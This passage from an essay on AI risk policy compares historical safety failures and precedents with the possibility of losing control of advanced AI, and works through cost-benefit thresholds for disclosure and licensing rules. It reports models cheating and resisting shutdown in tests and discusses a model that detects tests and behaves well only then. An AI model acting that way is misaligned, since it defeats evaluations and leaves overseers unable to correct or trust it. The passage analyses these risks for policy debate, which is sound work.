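Most safety rules came after accidents. Casper and colleagues warn that a good safety record can mislead, and cite the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine successful missions before it was destroyed in 1986. If each launch had carried a one in ten chance of disaster, the chance of nine successes would still have been about 39% (0.9⁹).

NASA could investigate its accidents and fly again, but some researchers fear that the first serious loss of control over an advanced AI system would be permanent. We cannot test this directly against history, because a disaster that killed everybody would leave no one to record it. The absence of such disasters from the past is therefore weak evidence that they can't happen.

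Narayanan and Kapoor reply that smaller failures would come first. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. Recent evidence partly supports them, since researchers found models cheating and resisting shutdown in tests before either behavior had caused a catastrophe. But this would hold only if a dangerous system behaved badly while people were still testing it, and Bommasani and colleagues note that models can often detect a test. A system that behaved well only when it detected a test could pass every one.

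The ozone treaty is the most encouraging precedent, because governments limited CFCs before the worst damage occurred. But chemists could measure in a laboratory how chlorine reacts with ozone, whereas AI researchers cannot yet measure how a system much more capable than its supervisors would behave. Experiments on weaker systems may be a poor guide.

### Policies that need further premises

Whatever one believes about superintelligence, past cases give good reason to collect evidence that companies do not control and to make those who profit from a harm pay for more of the damage. DuPont, General Motors and Meta all changed course when continuing as before became more expensive. The cases also give some reason to discount industry forecasts of what regulation will cost, such as the warning of mass refinery closures before the United States limited lead in petrol.

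Supporters of licensing or halting the training of advanced models also have to show that loss of control is likely enough to justify the restriction, that rival countries would not take the lead, that inspectors could detect cheating, and that researchers would use the extra time to make AI safer. Opponents rely on their own assumptions, such as that AI will be adopted slowly and that smaller failures will give useful warnings.

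Whether a policy is worth its cost depends on the probability of the disaster it addresses. Suppose, as an invented example, that a disaster would cost 1,000. Disclosure rules cost 1 and would avert a tenth of the loss, while a licensing system costs 50 and would avert half. Judged separately, disclosure is worth its cost if the chance of disaster is above 1%, and licensing if it is above 10%. Someone who puts the chance at 2% should therefore support only disclosure, while someone who puts it at 20% should support both, even if they agree on every fact about asbestos and ozone.
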